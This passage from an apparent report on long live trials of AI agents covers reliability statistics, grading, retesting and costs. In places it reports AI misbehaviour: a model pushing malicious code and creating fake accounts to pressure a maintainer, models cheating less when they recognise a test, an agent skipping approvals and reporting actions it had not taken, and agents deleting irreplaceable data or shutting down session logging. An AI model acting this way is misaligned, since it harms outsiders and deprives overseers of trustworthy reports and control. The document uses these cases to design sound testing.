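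### Live use and risk to third parties

Only live use shows how people respond to the agent. A trial can reasonably start with the developer's own staff, who can agree to take part and know how to stop the agent. But they also know a lot about how AI models fail, so they are likely to write better instructions and spot more mistakes than an ordinary accounts clerk. The trial will therefore eventually need outside organisations.

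The people at greatest risk may not know that a trial is under way. A supplier who receives a rude email or doesn't get paid never agreed to take part. Even a supposedly closed test can reach such people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of AI models when some of them took action against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). The attack did no real-world harm.

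Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

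A trial therefore cannot rely on the agent to recognise which people are real. AISI concludes that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. In the accounts office, the payment system could refuse any transfer above a small limit or to an unapproved account. The designer should also decide beforehand who can switch the agent off and who pays for its mistakes, and give suppliers the name of a person to call.

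These safeguards change what the trial measures. If a clerk approves every payment, the results will not support letting the agent pay suppliers without approval. The designer should decide which permissions the agent will finally have, grant them in stages, and count the results of each stage separately.

Such a trial never has everyone's full consent. Each email could end with a line telling suppliers that an AI agent wrote it, and honesty is a good reason to include it. Some suppliers would then write more carefully, and a few would try to trick the agent. If the agent's emails will carry that line in normal service, the trial should include those reactions.

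### Military operational testing and ARIA

The United States military has long tested equipment with the people who will use it. Under federal law, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond a small first production run until it has completed initial operational testing, in which typical military users try the weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions. Computer modelling alone does not meet this requirement, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat.

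The rule about employees would be worth copying, because a lot of human help went uncounted in Project Vend. An agent trial could limit the developer's staff to what they would do for a paying customer, such as answering support calls.

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that the US standards agency NIST launched in 2024, is closer in subject. It combines tests of the model, attacks by people who try to make the system misbehave, and field tests of ordinary use. Its pilot used short, simple chat tasks, such as planning meals or discussing television programmes without giving away the plot, so it offers little guidance on testing work that lasts weeks. ARIA does separate attacks from ordinary use, and an agent trial should too, because one determined attacker could cause more failures in an afternoon than a hundred suppliers would in a month.

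### Evaluation awareness

A model may notice signs of a test and act on them, whereas an aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. Recent models notice these signs often. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

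Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43 per cent, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. It measures something different from AISI's figure, which covers any episode in which the model considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits and counted the audits in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair because a tester cannot correct a result without knowing which way it is wrong.

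The designer cannot rely on the model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could identify evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed awareness of them in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic reported that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, though the difference has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

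Evidence about those effects is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. This fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate how often it takes shortcuts by a factor of about five.

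OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised or lowered its success rate a lot, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent that wrongly guesses a test's purpose could therefore fail at something it does properly in real work.

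*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. A designer therefore has to measure the effect for the agent being tested, because no standard correction would work for every model.

### Whether realism helps

For routine work, realism makes a test much harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests correctly. Its stated reasons were often obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

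AISI got a similar result with agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code and staged similar tasks in a simulation. The best model they tested told the two apart only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the models recognised the tests more easily when the same simulation staged opportunities to sabotage safety research.

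Souly and colleagues explain this by separating the environment from the task. Even if a tester makes the files, tools and users more lifelike, a job that the model would hardly ever be given in real use is still good evidence of a test.

Extra effort has made such scenarios slightly more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a staged conversation so that the simulator could make it more lifelike. They then asked the model whether the staged conversation or a real one was more realistic. If the imitation were perfect, the model would choose the staged one half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, but the more capable Opus 4.8 chose it only 7 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent.

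The more realistic scenarios also revealed different kinds of misbehaviour, and this difference may matter more than the scores. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when a staged user announced a harmful aim, but it was more likely to go along when the harm was a small part of routine work or built up gradually. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps and reported actions it had not taken. The cruder tests left less room for this. An accounts office should worry about both kinds of misbehaviour, and a test made up of openly harmful requests would probably miss them.

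Continuous work may also make models less suspicious than single questions do. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of episodes that required a single reply and 6 per cent of episodes in which they kept controlling a simulated robot. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the difference could be specific to that model. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others.

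A live trial avoids most of this problem for ordinary invoices, because they are real. The staged cases are harder to disguise. Of the 100 bank-detail changes in the example, about 90 would be old or invented, and a sudden run of them would look odd to a clerk as well as to a model. The designer can base them on frauds the office has met and spread them over the whole trial. The designer can also check whether a separate copy of the model can pick out the staged requests from a mix of real and staged ones. If it can do so easily, the results for bank-detail changes may not hold in service.

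The designer can then run some of the staged cases twice on a sealed copy of the system, once unchanged and once with a note that the case is a test. If the agent refuses a fraudulent change only when it sees the note, the office should not give it access to bank details. A small difference between the two runs is reassuring but less conclusive, since the agent may have recognised the test both times.

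Bad behaviour should count even when the agent's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was a test. An office agent that is careless whenever it suspects a test will sometimes be careless with a real supplier's money. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour after the July incident, in which Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. GPT-5.2's 5.4 per cent error rate on real conversations suggests the same risk.

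## How long to run the trial, what to record and when to stop

How long a trial should run depends on how rare the faults the designer wants to catch are and how long they take to develop. Running more agents at once helps catch rare faults, but catching faults that develop slowly requires a longer run.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an agent gets each task wrong with a small probability p. It gets n tasks in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn), so the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 1 − exp(−pn). Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same result for software that runs continuously, with time in place of tasks:

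P = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

A fault that occurs on average once per 100 hours has a 78 per cent chance of appearing in a 150-hour trial and a 95 per cent chance in a 300-hour one. For a fault that occurs on average once per 1,000 hours, the chances are 14 and 26 per cent.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a trial with no failures. An agent that fails on average once per 100 hours has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 hours without a failure, so after 300 clean hours the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. In general, this upper limit is 3 divided by the exposure. The trial does not show whether the true rate is far below the limit.

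Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point as a prediction in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and the program then runs for some number of hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running for that many hours again without failing. By their formula, an agent that has run for 300 hours without failing has a 13 per cent chance of running for another 2,000, roughly a working year, without failing.

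All these figures assume that the failure rate stays constant, that one failure does not make the next more likely, that somebody notices each failure, and that the tasks resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the last assumption strictly, requiring that the chance of drawing each test case equal its chance of arising in service. A trial of an office agent can break all four assumptions, because the agent's notes build up, its mistakes lead to further mistakes, the clerks stop checking its work, and the designer has staged extra fraud attempts. The formula therefore gives a best case, even when the staged cases are counted separately.

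### Hours, tasks and month-ends

Flying hours are a suitable measure of exposure for aircraft because the engines, pumps and screens are working the whole time. An agent could process forty invoices in an hour or only one, and it has little chance to fail while waiting for an approval. The designer should count exposure in units that reflect the opportunities for each fault to occur, which means invoices for wrong entries and days for expired access to a folder.

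A twelve-week trial might include 3,000 invoices but only three month-ends. If the agent handles all three without failing, its failure rate at month-end could be as high as 63 per cent, at the same 95 per cent confidence. More invoices won't lower that figure, but replaying last year's month-ends might.

The designer can also start from a pass mark. Suppose an office will accept at most one mishandled change of bank details in 100. The agent would have to handle 299 changes without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 changes, a tenth of the rate the office allows, would still be rejected about a quarter of the time. Using 473 changes and allowing one failure gives the same confidence, and the agent that fails once in 1,000 changes would pass 92 per cent of the time.

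A clean result is much weaker evidence when the fault is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much 520 clean results should change the odds between two possible failure rates. They multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly 14 when the rates are one in 100 attempts and one in 200, but by only 1.3 when the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000.

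Kaur recommends tests that separate good systems from bad ones more sharply. If a bad agent falls for a staged fraud nine times in ten and a good one once in ten, a single pass multiplies the odds that an agent is good by nine. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how an office could learn more from a few well-chosen staged frauds than from thousands of ordinary invoices.

A trial of any practical length gives almost no evidence about very rare disasters. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails once per 10 billion hours, testers would expect to run 10,000 copies for 114 years before seeing a failure. Protection against such disasters has to come from analysis, staged tests and hard limits on what the agent can do.

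### Why many copies do not replace a long run

Software is easy to copy, so a developer might run 1,000 agents for 300 hours each. This gives 300,000 agent-hours in 12.5 days. By the formula, the chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 100,000 hours is then 95 per cent. But no agent would have more than 300 hours of history, so the trial would miss a fault that needs, for example, 400 hours of accumulated memory.

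Boeing's 787 had a fault like this, unrelated to its battery fires. According to an FAA order in the Federal Register (2015), a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a fail-safe mode. If the four main units had started together, all four would do so at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. 248 days is 5,952 hours, more than all the 787's test flying. Running more aircraft would not have exposed the fault unless at least one stayed powered for the full 248 days.

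Agents can also develop faults slowly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated long use by giving agents 50 to 200 conversations in sequence and then asking about facts from earlier ones. The models themselves never changed. One system that repeatedly condensed its own notes, using Claude Haiku 5.5, had lost 88 per cent of the facts after 50 conversations. Another stored everything and lost none of the facts, but with the same model it gave an outdated value for 56 per cent of those that had changed. The wrong answers often looked normal.

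In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a chain of requests on the same software. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that had worked before. When a change broke existing tests, those tests usually covered an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent was damaging its own work. A tester who gave the agent a clean project for each request would have missed most of these failures.

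Both studies are simulations, and 50 of Zhu and colleagues' conversations contain only about 90,000 words. Replaying old invoices over a weekend could therefore expose many slow faults. The live trial would then need only a few long runs, mainly for the parts that involve people.

The length of the longest run could also become a limit on use. Until a software correction was ready, the FAA made airlines switch off the 787's power at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this with a requirement to install new software. An office that has tested an agent with twelve weeks of accumulated notes could have someone check or clear the notes every twelve weeks. Clearing them would also lose useful knowledge, so checking is probably better if someone has the time.

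### Failures that come together

The 787's four generator control units could not back each other up against this fault, because each contained the same counter. Copies of an AI model have far more in common, which affects both the statistics of a trial and the harm a fault can do after it.

Tasks from one workplace resemble each other. If an agent misreads the layout of one office's purchase orders, it will probably fail there repeatedly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research. With N tasks, B of them in each workplace, and a correlation ρ between results within a workplace, the trial is worth about

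N / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

independent tasks. With 1,000 tasks in 20 workplaces and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170. If none of the 1,000 tasks failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 1.8 per cent instead of 0.3.

Doubling the number of tasks in each workplace would raise the effective sample size only to about 183, while spreading the original 1,000 tasks over 100 workplaces would raise it to about 526. A designer with a fixed number of tasks has to weigh longer runs against more workplaces. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to calculate error margins from the grouped results themselves.

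Adding workplaces to a trial does not remove the weaknesses that every copy of a model shares. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each judged the same teammate in a card game. For the Claude models, all three were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. This matters when an office uses a second copy to check the first. If each copy gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one invoice in 2,500. If they are wrong together ten times as often, that becomes one in 250.

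Using a different developer's model may help, but perhaps not much. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that coding agents had written for the same task. Pairs of programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, though many pairs did not.

After release, a shared fault could reach every customer in the same week. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of this because a few similar models may power most agents. A trial report should therefore give results for the worst workplace as well as the average, and estimate what would happen if the worst fault found in the trial occurred everywhere at once.

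### What the log should contain

The log needs four kinds of entry:

- Defects are things the agent got wrong.
- Interventions are occasions when a person corrected, reminded or took over from the agent.
- Near misses are mistakes that a safeguard or luck stopped before they did harm. The team should grade them by what would have happened otherwise.
- User errors are mistakes by people, such as attaching last year's price list. If several clerks make the same one, the fault may lie in the agent's instructions, just as the Eclipse pilots' false stall warnings came from the flight manual.

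The team can then give each entry a severity. For an accounts office, the scale might look like this:

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone can correct it in minutes and no outsider notices | A misspelled supplier name | Record it |
| 2 | It wastes time or reaches an outsider but does no lasting harm | The same question sent to a supplier twice | Review it within a week |
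| 3 | It costs money, loses data or breaks a rule, but people can put it right | An invoice paid twice | Pause that kind of task |
| 4 | Nobody can undo it, or the agent hid what it had done | A payment to a fraudster | Stop the trial |

Each log entry should include the agent's version, the kind of task, whether the task was staged, who noticed the problem and how long that took. The log must also include the number of tasks that went well.

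Some failures draw no complaints. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), an account of months of software development with agents, describes memory systems that stopped working while everyone continued to trust them. A simple precaution is to ask the agent each week for a few facts it should have stored. It is better to hide these checks in ordinary tasks, because Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a task depended on a remembered fact than when someone asked for the fact directly.

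### Hidden failures in long work

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what such a log might contain. It covers 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated a computer or analysed biological data. People marked where each run first went wrong. An AI model then sorted all 6,967 mistakes into 78 types.

The exact number of types is not very reliable, because two AI models often disagreed about which type a mistake belonged to. They agreed much more on ten broad families, such as planning, memory and reasoning, so broad families would suit a trial log too.

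After its first mistake, an agent failed to complete the task in 69.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent it never noticed the mistake. In most of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. In the software work, 3 per cent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of those that followed a wrong one. A log that counts each wrong step separately would therefore overcount faults, so the team should link each mistake to the one that caused it. That won't always be possible, since about 43 per cent of the failed runs had no single turning point.

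Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Software agents overlooked most of their first mistakes but still completed the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. An accounts office has some checks of this kind, such as matching the ledger to the bank statement, but none that would catch a rude email to a supplier.

Rahman and colleagues also looked for harm in every run, including those the benchmark had counted as solved. They found 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75 per cent were irreversible. In one solved run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large folder that held the only copy of a long experiment. In another, it shut down the process recording its session.

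The count of 65 is uncertain because it depends on AI models' judgements, which varied most on this question. But even a few such cases show that a trial cannot rely on task completion. A keyword search missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions, so somebody or something has to read the full record. The team should also keep the log where the agent can't alter it or switch it off.

### Who grades the work

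People make mistakes when they grade long work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students reviewed recordings of agents using phones, and pairs of them agreed 88.4 per cent of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. For an office trial, the graders should understand accounts and should not work for the team that built the agent. Two of them should independently grade some of the same work, and a third should settle disagreements.

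AI graders do well on narrow questions with written standards. In *ClawTrack* (2026), an AI grader scored 50 steps from agents' work and agreed with experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found similarly close agreement when the AI grader had notes on what each task required. Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In *iOSWorld* (2026), an AI grader made no errors about whether an agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong 13 to 16 per cent of the time on questions such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

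Finding where a long run went wrong is much harder. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) attributes this to runs having hundreds of steps, each dependent on the ones before. The best of the six AI graders that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 27 per cent of failed software runs and 32 per cent of failed computer runs.

The graders also made different kinds of mistakes. In the software work, GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. Newer models may do better, but an office still has to measure the errors of the grader it uses.

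*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, reports that a more recent grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with people on 89.9 per cent of individual criteria. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people marked as passed. These rates come from a specially chosen sample of single criteria, so they may not apply to whole tasks, but they show how such errors could affect a trial.

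Suppose an agent really fails on 5 per cent of tasks. With those error rates, the grader would report almost 12 per cent, and nearly two-thirds of the reported failures would be false alarms. People who checked only the reported failures would remove the false alarms but would never find the failures that the grader had passed. They therefore need to grade a random sample of the passed work as well. Once they know the grader's error rates, they can correct its total:

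true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected failure rate is (11.7 − 7.9) / (84.2 − 7.9), or 5 per cent. When failures are uncommon, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the office thought the false-alarm rate was 6 per cent instead of 7.9, it would get about 7 per cent. An AI grader is good enough to sort thousands of invoices and point people to the doubtful ones, but people should grade every change of bank details themselves.

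### When to stop

The team should agree its stopping rules before the trial starts. Eclipse flew its 100 hours with no agreed pass mark. A severity 4 failure should stop the whole trial at once. A severity 3 failure should pause the kind of task in which it occurred until someone has found the cause. If the agent has used up its permitted failures on bank details, it can no longer pass that part of the trial, so there is little reason to expose more suppliers to its errors.

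Otherwise the trial should continue until it reaches the planned exposure. If the count restarts after each failure, an unreliable agent can eventually produce a clean run by chance, so the report must include every attempt. An agent that fails on average once per 100 hours has a 5 per cent chance of completing any given 300 hours without failure, but a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

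The person who can stop the trial should not be responsible for the launch date. The log should stay open for at least a month after the agent's last task, because a supplier may take that long to complain about a missing payment.

### Corrections during the trial

If the team corrects faults throughout the trial, its final figures will not describe any single version of the agent, as happened in Project Vend, but if it changes nothing, people have to work for weeks with faults that the team could have fixed. The simplest compromise is to split the trial into two phases. In the first, the team corrects whatever faults it finds. In the second, the agent stays exactly as customers will receive it, and only this phase counts towards the claimed failure rate.

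The first phase brings smaller gains as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control program whose developers corrected each fault as they found it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Common faults appear early, so later corrections mostly remove rare ones.

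A correction can also add a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

### Retesting after a model change

An engineer who adds a drain to a pitot probe can trace which systems the probe feeds, such as the airspeed computers and the stall warning, and so has little reason to repeat the landing gear flight tests. Complicated aircraft software is harder to divide up like this, but engineers can at least read the lines they changed and look for the code that uses them.

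Retraining a model can alter parameters it uses for every task, and nobody can list beforehand which behaviours will change. A developer might train a new version to be more careful with bank details and find that it now reads dates differently.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of older and newer models. Every newer model was more accurate on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but each also got some questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, the older models in five of the pairs had each solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer models failed on 17 to 40 of those.

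Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would show which answers an update was likely to break. Some signs helped with some tasks, but none worked for all. The models were small and answered each question once, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. The figures do show that a higher average score is not a good enough reason to skip the retest.

The retest should compare the two versions task by task. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases its release decisions on this comparison, looking especially at tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. A single run of each version can mislead, though, because an unchanged agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task will pass and then fail 16 per cent of them by chance. The tester should run each task several times, as in a consistency test, and see how often the old version's results differ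 between runs of the same task.

The person who makes the change should not see the old tests, because the revision might then fit those tests without preserving the behaviour they are meant to check. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), the software that revises an agent has access only to the tests for the new requirements, and the researchers then run hidden tests of what the agent could already do.

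A new model also inherits notes it did not write. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through some of their simulated histories. In the system that kept condensing its notes, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 added 64 percentage points to the share of stored facts that the system lost. Systems that stored the original text lost almost nothing. The office should therefore test a new model on a copy of the workspace it will take over, as well as on an empty one.

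How much of the earlier trial still counts depends on the change:

| Change | What it could affect | What to retest | Does the earlier exposure still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected note about one supplier | That supplier's invoices | Those invoices | Yes, with the failures left in the log |
| A repaired tool | Tasks that use the tool | Those tasks and a sample of others | Yes, for tasks that do not use it |
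| New instructions | Any task, because the model reads them each time | All the short tests, then a shorter live run | In part, if the versions perform alike |
| A new model | Any task, and how the agent reads its old notes | All the short tests, a long replay and a new live run | No, but the old log shows what to test |

The requirement in the last row is hard to meet when providers release new models every few months. An office can keep the tested model as long as the provider offers it, and use the long replay to decide whether a replacement is worth testing in a live run. If the replay finds no new failures, a shorter live run may be reasonable, though the office is then relying on its judgement that the two versions are alike.

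Bishop, a software safety researcher, argues that the case for critical software can also draw on outside safeguards and on correcting faults that appear in service. The argument about safeguards applies well to agents, but the argument about corrections is weaker if each correction means retraining the model, because retraining may introduce new faults.

### A sample verdict

For the invented accounts-office trial of 1,000 tasks, a verdict could read as follows:

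> **Version.** This verdict covers version 4.2 of the invoice agent, with the model, tools and instructions in the attached list. The agent may prepare payments but cannot send them. **Trial.** The agent worked in one office for twelve weeks, including three month-ends, and kept its notes throughout. We changed nothing during the trial. About 90 of the 1,000 tasks were staged. **Results.** The agent got 10 of 500 invoices wrong. If invoices fail independently, we are 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3.4 per cent. Many of the errors came from the same few suppliers, so the true rate could be higher. The agent also mishandled 12 of 200 supplier emails and 12 of 100 changes of bank details. Staff had to step in on 31 tasks, and we counted all of them as failures. **Permitted uses.** This office may use the agent to enter invoices and draft emails to suppliers. A clerk must approve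 every payment and read every email before it goes out. The office must not use the agent to change bank details. **Limits.** We could easily have missed a fault that affects fewer than about one task in 300. We have no evidence about other offices or about notes more than twelve weeks old, so someone must check the notes at least every twelve weeks. If anyone changes the model, tools, instructions or permissions, the office must stop using the agent until it has completed the retests for that change.

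## What an agent trial would cost and who would pay

To extend function and reliability testing to small jets, the FAA had to show that the benefits would justify the cost. In its 2010 proposal, it estimated that a typical programme would cost $317,066. This covers 165 flying hours (the 150-hour minimum plus an average overrun) at about $1,920 an hour. Testing an aircraft with a new type of engine would take twice the hours and cost $634,132.

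### The FAA's calculation

The FAA compared this cost with the cost of one fault, the Eclipse 500's undrained pitot probe. It estimated that the fault had cost $2.5 million across the 264 jets registered in the United States. It multiplied this by 0.7, its low estimate of the chance that a mandatory programme would have found the fault, which gives a benefit of about $1.8 million. The repair deadline came about a year and a half after the type certificate, so the FAA discounted the benefit at 7 per cent a year, to $1.6 million.

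That benefit is five times the cost of a 165-hour programme. But the Eclipse's new engine would have required the longer programme, so the benefit would have been only two and a half times the cost.

A bigger problem is that the FAA chose a fault it already knew about, whereas a manufacturer with a new design does not know whether the design has such a fault. If the chance that it does is q, the expected benefit is q × $1.6 million, and a 165-hour programme pays for itself only if q is above about 20 per cent. With a new engine, q must be above 40 per cent. The FAA did not estimate q, and a first-time manufacturer with a troubled programme is weak evidence of its value.

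The result also depends on how many aircraft the manufacturer sells. The pitot fault cost about $9,500 per jet. Under the FAA's other assumptions, a 165-hour programme that found the same fault would have cost more than it saved if the fleet had fewer than 53 jets.

However, the FAA called its figure a partial estimate. The figure left out the other four Eclipse faults that the FAA thought the flying might have revealed, and it put no value on lives. The FAA also took most of its cost data from a heavier jet, so the real cost may be lower. Preventing one crash could be worth more than all these sums, so the requirement may well be good value, but the FAA's calculation does not show that it is.

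### What agents and experts cost

The hourly price of an agent's work varies a lot. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, 1,044 agent-hours cost about $9,700, or roughly $9 an hour. The two most expensive models cost about $14 per task, while GPT-6 Astra got the second-highest score for about $6.

OpenAI's researchers use agents much more heavily. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at OpenAI's list prices. Researchers often run several agents at once, and they averaged about 46 agent-hours each per day. Dividing the median cost by the average running time gives roughly $53 an hour. The true figure is probably higher, because a few heavy users probably pull the average cost above the median. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents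 ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at up to $23,000 a day.

These figures go out of date quickly. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. Meanwhile, Roodman (2026) calculates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter. A computing budget from last quarter could therefore be far too high for the same work, or far too low if people now give the agents more to do.

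Prices for skilled people are steadier. The Decoder reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for experts who speed up AI training code. An experienced accountant might cost less. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which an agent did AI research and a person supervised it for one to two hours a day, watching for breakdowns and restarting it. But the agent was active for only about a tenth of the ten weeks and spent the rest waiting for computers or training runs, so a busier agent may need more supervision.

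### A small trial and a large one

The small trial is the hypothetical one in the accounts office, with 1,000 tasks over twelve weeks. In the large trial, agents work in 20 software teams, also for twelve weeks, and do 20,000 longer tasks. Each team uses as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher. Both budgets use 60 working days and a rate of $150 an hour for experts.

| Item | Small trial | Cost | Large trial | Cost |
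|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 120 expert hours | $18,000 | 120 expert hours per team | $360,000 |
| Computing | 300 agent-hours at $10 | $3,000 | $2,400 a day per team | $2,880,000 |
| Supervision | 1.5 hours a day at $60 an hour | $5,400 | 4 expert hours a day per team | $720,000 |
| Grading | 200 expert hours | $30,000 | AI grader, with people reviewing a fifth of tasks | $1,160,000 |
| Errors | 37 corrections at $60, plus a $5,000 reserve | $7,220 | $25,000 reserve per team | $500,000 |
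| Total before delay | | $63,620 | | $5,620,000 |

In the small trial, an accountant spends ten minutes grading each task, and a second accountant regrades a fifth of them. About 37 of the agent's 48 failures happen in real work, and each takes an hour to fix. The other 11 happen in staged changes of bank details and harm nobody.

Most of the small budget goes on people. Computing makes up less than 5 per cent of it, so cheaper models would hardly change the total. In the large trial, computing is about half the cost, and would rise to $27.6 million if every team used as much AI as OpenAI's heaviest users. Some of this money pays for work that the teams need, so it is not really a cost of the trial. If the teams would have paid for the agents anyway, the large trial adds only about $2.7 million.

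Grading is where the design of the trial affects the budget most. If people graded all 20,000 tasks at an hour each, it would cost $3 million. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) compares this with the cost of setting up an AI grader and having people review only some of the results. If C is the cost of setting up the AI grader, h the cost of a human grade, e the cost of an AI grade, r the share of tasks that people review and c the cost of each review, the AI grader becomes cheaper once the number of tasks passes

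N = C / (h − e − rc)

The large budget includes an assumed $200,000 for writing and checking the grader's instructions. Its running cost is based on an estimate, cited in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), that evaluation can easily consume 10 to 15 per cent of an organisation's spending on models in live use. At 12.5 per cent, this is $360,000, or $18 per task. People then review 4,000 tasks at $150 each, which adds $30 per task when spread across all 20,000. The AI grader becomes cheaper than having people grade every task after 200,000 / (150 − 18 − 30), or about 1,960 tasks. The accounts office has half that number and much quicker tasks, so it should use people.

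The reserves for errors are the least certain figures. A $5,000 reserve is enough for the accounts office only if the payment system blocks large transfers. Without such a limit, one payment to a fraudster could cost more than the rest of the trial.

### Comparison with the cost of short tests

The small trial is not especially expensive compared with some benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to measure consistency would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is almost exactly the FAA's price for 165 hours of flying. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers. Testing one agent on it eight times would cost over $75,000, more than the whole trial in the accounts office.

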